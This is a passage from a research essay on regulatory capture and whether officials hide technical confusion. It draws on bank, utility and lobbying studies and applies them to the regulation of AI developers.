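A less sophisticated regulator with no reason to hide her limits will tell the bank about them. Arguments above 0.5 are then useless to the bank, and it has to find a green ball that she can read. She lowers her minimum by 0.2, the difference in sophistication, from 0.432 to 0.232. The acceptable range is again 0.268 wide, so each bank faces the same odds and the same costs as it would with an expert, and the same banks get through. She decides exactly as well as the expert does. (She does need some understanding for this. If her sophistication were below 0.268, there would be no room for a range of that width.)

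The less sophisticated regulator has to behave like an expert if she wants to pass for one. An expert who sees an argument of complexity 0.6 either accepts it or shows what is wrong with it. The regulator cannot show what is wrong with it, so she accepts it.

A bank that draws a red ball of complexity 0.6 can take advantage of this by showing it and hoping that the regulator is the kind who can't read it. The bank doesn't know which kind it faces, so the trick works half the time and is worth 10 on average. Or the bank can keep drawing until it finds a green ball that would satisfy either kind. Good banks mostly keep drawing, because they have plenty of green balls. Only about 5% of them are willing to gamble, compared with 43% of bad banks.

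Because so many bad banks now gamble, the banks that show an expert a green ball are better on average than before. The expert can lower her minimum from 0.432 to 0.327 and still be right to accept. The concealing regulator has to copy her, but can read only the arguments between 0.327 and 0.5, a little under half of the acceptable range, and approves the rest without knowing what they show.

The paper gives the minimums in the table below. The other figures come from putting the example's numbers into the paper's formulas. The costs exclude what banks spend on arguments.

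| Regulator | Minimum complexity | Good banks left unregulated | Bad banks left unregulated | Average cost to society per bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, when nobody conceals | 0.432 | 99% | 66% | 4.40 |
| Less sophisticated, admits it | 0.232 | 99% | 66% | 4.40 |
| Expert, when others conceal | 0.327 | 99% | 66% | 4.40 |
| Less sophisticated, conceals it | 0.327 | Almost 100% | 95% | 4.92 |

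Without regulation, the average cost would be 5.00. The regulator who conceals her confusion does only slightly better, even though she has the same training as the one who admits her limits. Her decisions get worse as banks become more sophisticated. When the bank's sophistication reaches 0.94, she cannot understand any of the arguments she is supposed to accept.

In this model, the expertise gap does harm only if the regulator conceals it, and a regulator who understands as much as the bank has nothing to conceal. This bears on the fifth premise of the embarrassment hypothesis, that embarrassment adds to the effects of lobbying and the expertise gap, because the harm in the model requires both the gap and the concealment. A researcher who compared embarrassed and unembarrassed officials might therefore find no difference among those who know nearly as much as the company, but a large one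 among those who know much less.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that colour has nothing to do with complexity. Simple arguments are then as informative as complex ones, so a regulator who insists on a plain explanation misses nothing. That may often be true, since companies can sometimes explain themselves perfectly well in ordinary language. But the evidence that an AI model is dangerous might lie in a statistical pattern that nobody can put simply. An official who considered only simple arguments would miss it, and her ignorance would do harm even if she admitted it. Hakenes and Schnabel show that admitting ignorance can make up for it, but they assume that companies can make their case in simpler terms.

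### Why a failed bank costs less than an admission

Hakenes and Schnabel at first simply assume that the less sophisticated regulator wants to hide her limits. They then give her a reason to do so. After she decides, others see whether the bank gets into trouble, and her next salary depends on how sophisticated they think she is.

If she rejects an argument without refuting it, everyone realises that she is not an expert, but if she approves it, they learn very little. In the example, observers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that she is an expert. Admitting confusion would lower this to zero, whereas approving a bank lowers it to about 48% if the bank survives and about 43% if it fails.

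So a bank failure on the regulator's watch damages her career far less than admitting that she did not follow the bank's argument. Experts approve most bad banks too, so a failure is weak evidence against anyone. This gives some theoretical support to the fourth premise, that hiding confusion favours the company.

The size of the effect depends on how much reputation is worth. If it is worth less, only some of the less sophisticated regulators bluff. Hakenes and Schnabel have no data on real regulators, and their figures are only for illustration. One pair of figures is inconsistent, since strict regulation costs the bank 20 but costs society, which includes the bank, only 4.4. The mismatch doesn't affect the percentages, which depend on the ratio of 20 to the price of a draw and the ratio of 4.4 to 10. Finding out whether career concerns change what real regulators decide requires data,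 such as Clare Leaver's study of American utility commissions.

A later version, by Schnabel and Hakenes (2014), has the same title, but its summary refers to "reputational concerns" instead of career concerns. The broader term also covers officials who don't expect a better-paid job but still care what their colleagues think of them.

### Three remedies

According to the model, simplifying the rules, narrowing the gap in skill and pay, or protecting regulators from career pressure could reduce the damage.

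Simpler rules leave less room for complex arguments. If a bank must hold capital equal to a fixed share of its total assets, the regulator doesn't need to judge the bank's estimates of risk. In the example, a rule that made every argument above 0.5 irrelevant would let both kinds of regulator understand every argument the bank could use. Hakenes and Schnabel therefore think that a less sophisticated system may be better than one based on banks' own models, though in 2013 they expected policy to move the other way. As a fallback, they suggest adding a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, called a leverage ratio, to the existing rules. A leverage ratio ignores how risky the assets are, but it guarantees some protection.

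Capital rules that ignore risk have their own drawbacks. Schnabel also co-wrote *Regulatory complexity and the quest for robust regulation* (Gai, Kemp and colleagues, 2019), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. It warns that a simpler capital rule could treat very different risks alike and so discourage firms from choosing the safer ones. In *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, Colliard (2015) models banks that choose their risk models strategically, and finds that capital ratios that ignore risk are counter-productive. He also finds that penalising banks that report low risk and then suffer abnormal losses is a powerful tool, although the penalties need amending for rare and extreme losses. Hakenes and Schnabel's model includes no such penalty, so a bank that fools its regulator faces no consequences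 later. Such penalties are attractive where officials know less than companies, because an official can see a large loss without having understood the company's earlier argument.

Simpler banking rules still have supporters. A contribution to Eurofi's *Simplifying EU banking regulation* (2026) proposes replacing risk-based capital requirements with a leverage ratio for small banks that have simple business models and operate mainly in the euro area. It aims to fit the rules to less complex, more cautious banks. Hakenes and Schnabel's reasoning would apply more strongly to large banks, whose arguments supervisors are least able to follow.

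A simple rule for AI might depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. A more complex rule might require the developer to show that the model is safe. An official could check compliance with the simple rule without following a long technical argument, but that rule would apply equally to a harmless model and a dangerous one trained with the same computing power.

Narrowing the gap means raising regulators' sophistication towards the bank's. Hakenes and Schnabel think this would require sharply higher pay for regulators in most countries, so that regulators could compete with banks for the best people. In the example, damage from concealment disappears once the less sophisticated regulators reach 0.7. But the bank's sophistication is fixed in the model. Gai and colleagues argue that firms have an incentive to take up ever more complex activities to keep their advantage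 over supervisors, in which case the level that better-paid regulators need to reach may keep rising.

Hiring only a few experts could also backfire. If everyone knew that no regulator was an expert, regulators would have no reputation for expertise to lose by asking for simpler arguments. Once an agency has some experts, the other regulators may hide their confusion to pass for them. The model therefore implies that an agency's first few experts could make their less expert colleagues worse regulators, if those colleagues care enough about their reputations and nobody can tell the two groups apart. This would not happen if the experts had a different title or did a separate job.

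Protecting regulators from career pressure makes the gap harmless without closing it. Hakenes and Schnabel mention this remedy but do not say how to carry it out. Secure posts might help, as might salaries that do not depend on looking clever. A private meeting could also be enough, because in the model the regulator has to tell only the bank that she cannot follow complex arguments, and she loses nothing if her future employers never hear of it. This would not work if the bank were one of those employers. But removing career pressure may weaken regulators' incentive to learn, which the model cannot capture because its regulators never become more sophisticated.

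### From bank supervision to AI

Hakenes and Schnabel think regulators are most open to this kind of persuasion when negotiating with an individual bank about the rules that should apply to it. An official deciding whether a particular developer's safety tests are good enough is in a similar position. Much of AI policy is different, though, and several of the differences affect what the model predicts.

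The most important difference between the model and AI regulation is what happens if nobody makes an argument. The regulator in the model will act unless the bank persuades her not to. With AI there is often no rule to begin with, and passing one takes a majority, time and an agreed text. A developer that is content without a rule may not need to persuade anyone. Something similar can happen in the model. If the regulator already thinks a bank is likely enough to be good, the bank presents no argument and stays unregulated. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models how AI companies respond to safety requirements, includes a case with no requirement. In that case, the companies choose how much to invest and bargain over revenue without having to persuade a confused official.

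If campaigners for a new law, rather than the developer, have to persuade a legislator, her wish to hide confusion might help them, because she would approve their technical arguments for the same reason that the regulator approves the bank's. On this reasoning, hiding confusion will usually favour the developer when the government has already drafted a requirement and the developer wants an exemption, a delay or a weaker test. This advantage is much less clear when a legislature has not yet decided to do anything.

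A legislator can also vote with her party without anyone concluding that she doesn't understand the engineering, whereas a technical regulator has to give technical reasons. The model therefore describes a regulator, or a committee's technology specialist, better than it describes an ordinary legislator.

The regulator in the model also hears from only one side and can consider only one argument. She has no staff, rival company or university laboratory to consult, though anyone who could read the ball might tell her that it was red. This simplification makes officials look more vulnerable than they are. The model also makes them look less vulnerable than they are by leaving out false evidence, since a real official may hear that a test takes four months when it takes four weeks.

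Developers acknowledge that they do not fully understand how their AI models work. The bank in the model knows whether it is good or bad, and its arguments are informative partly because a bad bank knows that it has few green balls and often decides not to search. A developer that didn't know whether its AI model was dangerous would have the same reasons to start searching either way. It might begin to suspect a problem after drawing several red balls in a row, but an official would still learn less from its favourable argument than the regulator learns from the bank's. The developers' uncertainty may also help officials. If the company's own engineers say that nobody knows why an AI model behaves as it does, an official reveals little about her own competence by saying that she doesn't know either.

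Some developers ask for regulation, whereas every bank in the model wants to avoid it. A developer may want a rule because it fears what the technology could do, or because the rule would cost its competitors more. Either way, it will look for arguments in favour, and an official who is hiding her confusion may approve a rule she does not understand. Hakenes and Schnabel's conclusion that concealment leads to too little regulation would not hold in these cases. The result could be a rule that suits one company, as in Stigler's account of firms that use regulation to keep out competitors.

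Companies may also get their way for reasons the model leaves out. Hakenes and Schnabel set aside social ties, bribes and the hope of a well-paid job at a bank. They also leave out legal battles, and quote the economist Gylfi Zoega's description of two lawyers from a regulator arriving at a bank to find nineteen lawyers waiting for them. Capture also doesn't require a regulator who worries about her reputation, since *A Theory of Soft Capture* derives it from how information passes between those involved.

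### Reputation without shame

The regulator in the model has felt incompetence only in the sense that she correctly judges that she cannot follow the argument. She feels no emotion about it and chooses the larger of two salaries. In the terms Chandrasekhar and colleagues used for their experiment in Indian villages, she has a signalling motive for keeping quiet but no shame. Officials who are not embarrassed can therefore still conceal their confusion, as long as their prospects depend on looking competent.

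Without shame, the model also predicts that a regulator will freely ask for simpler arguments if everyone already knows she is not an expert, because she has no reputation to protect. This may be wrong. In the villages, people whose low scores were already known to their advisers were much less likely to go for help. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also warn that a model that ignores shame where it exists can produce seriously biased estimates of signalling. A researcher studying officials might therefore blame career concerns for silence that comes partly from shame. Secure posts and fixed salaries would then help less than expected, because an official with nothing to lose professionally might still be unwilling to tell a company's engineer that she did not understand.

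## Evidence from utility and bank regulators

The regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's model protects her reputation by approving arguments she cannot follow. The best attempt to test whether real regulators go easy on companies for a similar reason is Leaver's (2009) *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, a study of the public utility commissions that set electricity prices in American states. The evidence from banking is a survey of Dutch supervisors and several accounts of what went wrong before the financial crisis.

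The economist George Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972 for regulators who try to keep companies from complaining because they hope to work for them later. Leaver thinks legislation has since largely closed off those jobs, and that regulators now worry about their standing with other employers and their professional peers. She quotes a manager in Britain's National Health Service who, after nearly 20 years there, did not intend to make a mistake that someone could criticise.

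### Why a weak regulator is lenient

In Leaver's model, a utility's costs are either low or high, with equal probability. The regulator should cut its prices if costs are low and leave them alone if costs are high. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only an estimate. Able regulators estimate correctly more often than less able ones, and each regulator knows her own ability, but outsiders do not.

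The company always prefers leniency, and it can choose which of the regulator's mistakes to publicise. It lets her know that it will complain loudly if she is tough when its costs are high, and say nothing if she is lenient when they are low. Outsiders therefore learn whether a tough decision was right, but not whether a lenient one was.

Suppose an able regulator is right 90% of the time and a less able one 60% of the time, and that outsiders at first think any given regulator is equally likely to be either. If all regulators act on their estimates, outsiders will put the chance that a regulator is able at 60% after a correct tough decision, 20% after a mistaken one and 50% after a lenient one. An able regulator whose estimate calls for toughness can expect 56% if she acts on it (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20), which is more than the 50% she would get for leniency. A less able regulator can expect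 only 44% (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20), so she looks better if she is lenient, even when her own estimate calls for toughness.

She also values deciding correctly, so she gives way only if reputation matters enough to her. With these numbers, she has to value outsiders being certain that she is able at least 3.3 times as much as making the right decision. Even then she is sometimes tough, because if outsiders expected weak regulators always to be lenient, one tough decision would convince them that she was able, and she would be tempted to make one.

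The bias depends on outsiders learning about only one kind of mistake. If they learned about both kinds, or about neither, less able regulators would follow their own estimates.

Leaver's theory comes close to the embarrassment hypothesis. The less able regulator knows her limits and hides them, while an able colleague with the same ambitions, facing the same threat, does her job properly. But the less able regulator has evidence that the company's costs are low and ignores it. She is not deferring to the company's judgement, and the theory does not require the company to have confused her.

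### The evidence from terms of office

Leaver could not observe how much commissioners cared about their reputations, so she used the length of their terms. A commissioner on a short term will soon need another job, and her reputation should matter more to her. In the model, the weight of reputation relative to doing the job well is

1 / [(1 + i)^(T+1) − 1]

where T is the number of years in the term and i is the rate at which she discounts the future. At a discount rate of 5%, the weight is 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term. The weak regulator in the example, whose threshold was 3.3, would give way on the shorter term but not on the longer one.

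Longer terms should therefore lead to more formal reviews of a utility's prices, mainly when its costs are falling, because the utility keeps the savings until a review lowers its prices. Under the standard theory of capture, longer terms should instead lead to fewer reviews, because the company and the commissioner have more time to build the trust that a corrupt bargain needs.

Her working paper of the same title, Leaver (2007), describes the data, which cover 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms during those years, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. Pennsylvania made the largest cut, from ten years to five. In the five states, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from about 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in the 24 states that kept long terms. The fall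 was 26 percentage points larger where terms had changed, but with only five such states the estimate is imprecise (its standard error is 15 points) and statistically significant only at the 10% level.

Leaver's other results point the same way. She added six states that had cut terms before 1982 and found that reviews dropped abruptly, by about 20 percentage points, around the time of the cut. She also ran regressions on all 99 utilities that allowed for differences between companies, commissions and states. The yearly chance of a review was about 6 points higher with six-year terms than with five-year terms. The difference was 12 points for utilities whose operating expenses had fallen most and zero for those whose expenses had risen most, as her theory predicts.

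The records do not reliably show whether the commission or the company asked for a review, and companies usually ask because they want to charge more. Each extra year of term length went with a household price about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour, whereas prices should have been higher if longer terms had merely encouraged such requests. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 per household per year, but her calculation assumes that a household uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the usual American figure. At the usual figure, the saving would be about $7.

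### Other explanations for the utility results

Leaver concludes that the data "soundly reject" the capture hypothesis. She is more cautious about her own theory, mainly because new commissioners may need time to learn the job. Short terms mean more newcomers, who might start fewer reviews because they do not yet know how, rather than to hide a lack of expertise.

Leaver gives two reasons to doubt that learning explains everything. First, reviews fell as soon as a legislature shortened commissioners' terms, though the change would not have reduced their experience. Second, when she added a rough measure of experience to the regressions, the link between term length and reviews in periods of falling costs became stronger. The first reason holds only if the shorter terms applied to sitting commissioners. If they applied only to new appointees, the commissioners with short terms were also those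 with no experience. Leaver says the cleanest test would follow individual commissioners and compare those with equal experience but different amounts of time left in office. She did not have the data for it.

The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* objects that Leaver rejected only a narrow kind of capture, in which a company offers a bribe or favour and reputation plays no part. Companies may also influence regulators through the regulators' concern for their own reputations. A large utility can afford more lawyers and publicity than a small one, so commissioners have more to fear from its complaints, and it may also be the future employer whose opinion they worry about. The essay suggests checking whether commissioners on short terms avoid reviewing large utilities in particular. Leaver did not make that comparison, and she accepts that her data cannot rule out a mixture of motives.

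She had no measure of how able commissioners were or felt, which is a more serious gap for the embarrassment hypothesis. In her theory only the less able give way, but her figures would look much the same if every commissioner, however competent, disliked bad publicity and had more to lose from it near the end of a term. The study is fairly good evidence that fear of criticism makes regulators lenient, but it does not show that the fear comes from doubts about their own competence.

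The conditions that produce the bias may well exist in AI policy. A developer will complain immediately if an official demands a needless safety test, but years may pass before anyone notices that the official waived a necessary one. Leaver suggests helping people with opposing interests to complain too, and having independent auditors publicise good decisions as well as bad ones. She also sees a case for appointing older career civil servants, because mid-career professionals in short posts have the most reason to worry about their next job. She does not recommend permanent posts, because bribery might become a problem if reputation no longer mattered.

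### Regulators who identify with bankers

Some bank regulators seemed to agree with the banks, which fear of criticism does not explain. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asks why American agencies so often adopted the financial industry's positions in the two decades before the crisis. He thinks regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, from people of higher status and from people they know socially. He calls these channels identity, status and relationships.

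Group loyalty can form so easily that, in experiments, people give more money to members of their own group even when researchers assigned the groups at random. Kwak thinks financial regulators tended to see themselves as guardians of efficient markets, or to side with bankers, partly because before 2010 no federal agency had consumer protection as its main task. That year, staff setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. One of its executives introduced himself to an employee of the bank's existing regulator, thinking the person was from the bureau, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

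Status can bring advantages unrelated to merit. In one experiment, participants offered more money to players the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in effect at random. Bankers were rich, gave large sums to universities and museums, and could cite Nobel laureates in support of their views. When banks proposed using their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed, Kwak writes, regulators "who might not understand the math" had to choose between an old approach that everyone knew was wrong and a new one that famous economists supported.

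People find it harder to make a decision that will hurt someone they have a relationship with. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a friendly meeting at the US Treasury more sympathetic to the officials there and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little". Regulators see far more of the industry than of its critics, and often share schools, former employers and friends with its representatives.

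The example of the statistical models comes closest to supporting the embarrassment hypothesis, because the regulators may have known that they could not judge the mathematics. But if a regulator would still follow a famous economist after publicly admitting that she did not understand the equations, the economist's status is enough to explain her decision.

Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs and researchers can hardly run experiments on real regulatory policy. Many of the decisions he criticises also had a respectable defence at the time, for instance that freer competition would make credit cheaper. He infers how regulators behave from psychological evidence that comes largely from laboratory games. He still thinks it would be a mistake to guard only against bribery just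 because other kinds of influence are harder to test.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014), Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan tried to measure one of Kwak's channels. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to financial supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority, and analysed 254 responses. The respondents had worked in the financial sector for an average of 4.9 years before becoming supervisors.

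To measure how strongly supervisors identified with the sector, the researchers asked them to rate six statements from 1 to 7. One was that criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult, and another was that they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. The average was 3.2, so most did not identify strongly with the sector. The researchers also asked supervisors how strongly they identified with being a supervisor and how their boss would rate their performance.

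The effects were small. On average, supervisors with an extra 6.4 years in finance (one standard deviation) identified with the sector 0.18 standard deviations more strongly. Supervisors who identified with it one standard deviation more strongly performed 0.17 standard deviations worse on average, or about an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale. The link between identification and performance was stronger among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession (roughly −0.37) and almost vanished among those who identified strongly with it (−0.03). Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend strengthening supervisors' professional identity, for example through training and professional associations.

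The main result, a negative link between identification with finance and performance, also appears only when the analysis holds professional identification constant. Without that adjustment, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Supervisors who identified with finance also tended to identify with their own profession, and those who identified with their profession tended to perform better. The adjustment is reasonable, but the finding would be more convincing if it did not need one.

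The measure of performance is a bigger problem. It covers whether a supervisor completes assigned duties and does what others expect of her, and a very lenient supervisor can do both. In an agency that dislikes confrontation, her boss might even rate her highly for being lenient. A later study of supervisors at two Dutch agencies by Veltrop and colleagues addresses this problem with an experiment, and finds that identifying with the financial sector leads to more lenient supervision. It also finds that past work in finance encourages leniency by increasing identification with the sector, and that a strong professional identity weakens this effect.

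These results fit the embarrassment hypothesis poorly. Former bankers should be among the supervisors least likely to feel lost when a bank explains its risk models. If feeling incompetent were the main cause of leniency, former bankers should be tougher than their colleagues, but the Dutch studies suggest that their background makes them more lenient. Embarrassment could still affect supervisors who have never worked in a bank. The 2014 questionnaire had no question about how well respondents thought they understood the firms they supervised.

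### Two reports on deferential supervisors

After the financial crisis, reports on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and on Ireland's financial authorities accused supervisors of deference. Their conduct was deference in the sense used here only if they failed to test what banks told them, not if they saw a problem and did not press it.

In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a Columbia professor and former banker, to examine how it supervised banks. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim worked with eight senior staff members, who felt free to be blunt because they expected the report to remain internal. This is some evidence that officials are franker in private about failings in supervision.

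Beim found "excessive deference" to banks and a reluctance to press them to change, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump*. Examiners depended on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and many believed that avoiding confrontation helped. Their deference seems to have been more a way of working than a result of embarrassment. An examiner may understand a problem and still keep quiet because she needs the bank's continued cooperation.

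Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reports that Beim also found that the New York Fed discouraged independent thinking and that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down". These employees understood enough to object, but they had reason to fear the reaction inside their own institution. The same treatment would probably discourage basic questions too, since few people admit confusion in a place that punishes dissent. This makes it likely that employees at the New York Fed concealed confusion, but it is not evidence that any of them did.

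In a 1997 study, Beim recommended that the New York Fed spend more time understanding the businesses it supervised and monitor banks continuously instead of relying on a single examination at the end of the year. Closer contact may have improved examiners' knowledge, but it may also have made them more dependent on the relationships that he criticised in 2009.

*The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) covers the years 2003 to 2008. Patrick Honohan had become governor of the central bank by the time he submitted the report, so he was judging his own institution. RTÉ's *Honohan finds 'comprehensive failure' by banks* quotes the report's description of the authorities' approach to banks as "timid", "excessively deferential" and "accommodating".

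The Irish Times' *Regulators showed 'unduly deferential approach' to banks* quotes a more suggestive phrase, "deference and diffidence", which Honohan blamed for a lack of decisive action. His example was the 2006 rules that made banks hold more capital against mortgages that were large relative to the home's value. The authorities meant the rules mainly as a warning, yet adopted them only after "prolonged and agonised debate". Honohan also criticised waiting for clearer evidence, because delay had its own drawbacks.

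Of the terms in these reports, "diffidence" comes closest to felt incompetence, because it means a lack of confidence. But it could describe an official who doubts her technical judgement, her authority to intervene or her chances of winning a dispute with a bank. The agonising over the 2006 rules could equally reflect fear of being blamed for ending a property boom.

Supervisors who asked banks few questions may also just have been following policy. The Oireachtas' *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of Ireland's parliamentary inquiry into the crisis, found that the Financial Regulator took a "light touch" approach that avoided intruding on banks. It also found that until 2008 almost everyone accepted, without any substantial test or challenge, that the property market would have a "soft landing". This is closer to deference as defined here, but supervisors were deferring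 to a general consensus and not only to the banks. Better technical skills might have helped them question it, but the belief was so widespread that supervisors' lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation.

### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments after, for example, illness or redundancy. British firms had sold about £44 billion of it since 1990, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Understanding PPI redress*, and many of the sales were unfair. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which oversaw the industry at the time, was slow to stop the unfair sales. This looks like a clear case of a regulator under the industry's influence.

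Heims (2025), in *The limits of regulatory capture*, argues that people turn to capture as an explanation too easily. She traced the FSA's decisions step by step and compared three explanations for them: industry influence, the agency's concern for its own reputation, and its blind spots (problems it failed to notice). She concludes that all three are needed to explain how the FSA acted.

In 2012 the agency admitted that it had failed to see how profitable the insurance was for banks, as Anker (2012) reported in *City regulator*. It also said that the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008 had left too few resources for protecting consumers. Both explanations are somewhat convenient for an agency accused of weakness, but neither is implausible.

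Officials can't feel embarrassed about blind spots they don't know they have. Heims discusses her wider research in an interview with Futurum Careers, *Do industries influence government regulatory agencies?*, and says that regulators sometimes make bad decisions because little was known at the time. She adds that they tend to trust the companies they regulate and may not consider that some of those companies behave unethically. Such trust can lead officials to defer to companies even when they feel entirely competent.

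Concern for reputation is the part of Heims's explanation that most resembles Leaver's theory. But an agency can worry about how the public sees it even if none of its staff doubt their technical ability.

### Grading the evidence

The table grades how well each source supports three possible motives for going easy on companies.

| Source | Embarrassment about expertise | General fear of criticism | Admiration for or identification with industry |
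|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver on utilities | Weak: central to the theory, but not measured | Moderate | Not tested |
| Kwak on American bank regulators | Weak: one suggestive example | Weak | Plausible but unproven |
| Veltrop and de Haan on Dutch supervisors | Not measured | Not measured | Weak, though the later experiment strengthens it |
| Beim on the New York Fed | None directly | Moderate: fear of colleagues and superiors | Weak: reliance on good relationships |
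| Honohan and colleagues on Ireland | Weak: "diffidence" is ambiguous | Moderate | Weak |
| Heims on payment protection insurance | None directly | Moderate: concern for the agency's reputation | Weak: trust more than admiration |

The evidence is strongest for a general fear of criticism. None of these sources isolates embarrassment about lacking expertise, partly because nobody asked about it. Researchers could use a questionnaire like the Dutch one to ask supervisors how well they understand the models used by the banks they oversee, and how often they have left an argument unchallenged because they could not follow it.

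## Lobbying, money and thin staffing as rival explanations

An official who isn't hiding any confusion can still leave a developer's argument unchallenged. She may have agreed with the company before its lobbyist arrived, she may need its donations, or she may have nobody on her staff who can check its claims. Political scientists and economists have studied lobbying, money and thin staffing for decades, mostly in American legislatures. If these fully explain why officials defer, there is no need for the embarrassment hypothesis.

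### Free help for legislators who already agree

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, reject the usual view that lobbying is mainly a way to buy votes or change minds, because several facts fit it badly. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already support them. The typical donation from a political action committee, a fund through which a group gives money to candidates, was well under $1,000. In one careful study of farm groups, the extra donations that went with favourable votes on the 1985 farm bill came to only $180. Legislators also regularly meet think tanks and public interest groups that have no money or voters to offer them.

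Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators are short of time. Lobbyists supply policy analysis, information about how others will vote, and labour such as drafting a speech. Suppose a legislator spends 30 of her 100 hours of staff time on AI. If a lobbyist saves her office 20 hours of work on AI and she keeps to the same proportions, AI gains only 6 hours and her other interests gain 14. A keener colleague who spends 80 of her 100 hours on AI would gain 16 hours for it. Lobbyists therefore do best by helping their strongest allies.

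In practice, a legislator has to do some work of her own to use a lobbyist's help, so Hall and Deardorff compare it to a matching grant. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour her staff spend on AI, 30 hours of staff time produce 60 hours' worth of work. Since each staff hour on AI now achieves twice as much, she may also move staff to AI from other subjects.

This kind of lobbying can change policy without changing anyone's opinion. A legislator who has always opposed mandatory safety tests is still expressing her own view when she reads out a speech that a developer wrote for her, even though she looks as if she is deferring. She defers only on any factual claims in the speech that she has not checked.

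Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach undecided legislators, because they cannot be sure how those legislators will use the help. The embarrassment hypothesis suggests the opposite, since an undecided official who cannot follow the argument should be a very good target. Most of the research that Hall and Deardorff review finds that lobbyists concentrate on their allies, which suggests that lobbyists in Congress do not mainly exploit confusion. Other studies find that they approach undecided legislators as well. Hall and Deardorff offer hypotheses but no estimates of their own, so their paper does not show how much of lobbyists' influence comes from free help.

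Lobbying legislators can also affect regulators. Hall and Miler apply the theory to legislators who challenge an agency's decisions. Mounting a challenge takes a lot of effort, and lobbyists reduce that effort for legislators who are willing to act. A regulator who gives way to a company may therefore understand its argument but want to avoid an investigation by the company's allies in Congress.

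### Donations and connections

The effect of donations is hard to measure because companies tend to give to politicians who already favour them. *Captured by financial institutions?* (Mosk, 2021) describes a study by Mosk and Adams that tries to get round this by following the same members of Congress over time. They used 631 letters in which the ten largest American finance trade associations stated their positions on 581 bills between 1999 and 2018. When the associations' donations to a member rose by one standard deviation, the member became 1.8 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill they supported. Members who received more money were also more likely to introduce such bills and to back them in committee, where fewer people are watching.

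The comparison rules out differences in ideology that stay fixed throughout a member's career, but a member might move closer to the industry for some other reason and attract more money as a result. Even taken at face value, the effect on votes is small, though it can matter on a close vote or across many members.

Companies also pay for lobbyists, and the fees give some idea of what the companies think they are buying. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) covers about 37,000 people who lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2008. It counts a lobbyist as connected to a politician if he had donated to her campaign, and as a specialist if he worked on a narrow range of issues.

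When politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to switch to the subjects those committees covered. The overlap between a politician's new subjects and a lobbyist's was 17% to 77% higher when the two were connected, depending on the method. A lobbyist who switches from health care to defence because a politician he knows did so is probably not selling deep knowledge of defence.

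Lobbying fees also suggest that clients value connections more than expertise. Firms charged 3–5% more when the work involved a specialist in the subject and 8–10% more when it involved someone with a relevant connection. Among individual lobbyists with at least six years' experience, specialists earned no premium, but those with five or more connections did.

Politicians seem readier to cross party lines for lobbyists who know the subject. About 17% of the generalists connected to a typical politician came from the other party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while generalists from her own party made up 59.1%.

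These figures can neither confirm nor rule out the embarrassment hypothesis, because Bertrand and colleagues had no record of what anyone said in the meetings. If officials give way because they cannot follow technical arguments, companies should pay most for people who can make them, and the figures seem to count against that. But fees reflect scarcity as well as usefulness, and a developer already has plenty of engineers, so it may need to hire lobbyists only for introductions. Connections might also be valuable partly because of embarrassment, since an official may find it easier to admit confusion to a lobbyist she has known for years.

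### Legislatures with too few staff

The best evidence on thin staffing comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators write "model bills" for legislators to introduce in their own states. Companies pay $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators pay $50. ALEC makes no campaign donations, so it is useful for studying other means of influence.

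For *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) obtained an internal list of 231 state laws that ALEC counted as based on its proposals in 1995. He combined it with a survey of state legislators and compared 49 states. His model predicted 14 ALEC bills in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, relative to campaigning and casework, and about two in the state whose legislators spent the most. States with more professional legislatures, meaning higher salaries, larger budgets and longer sessions, also enacted fewer ALEC bills. In the most conservative state, the model predicted 11 more bills with the least professional legislature than with the most professional one. In the most liberal state, the difference was three bills, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

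He then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Those who led no committees took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those who held at least three leadership posts, which usually bring more staff. Among the most conservative legislators, the figures were 35% and 10%. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, in which free help is worth most to a legislator who agrees with the group and has little staff.

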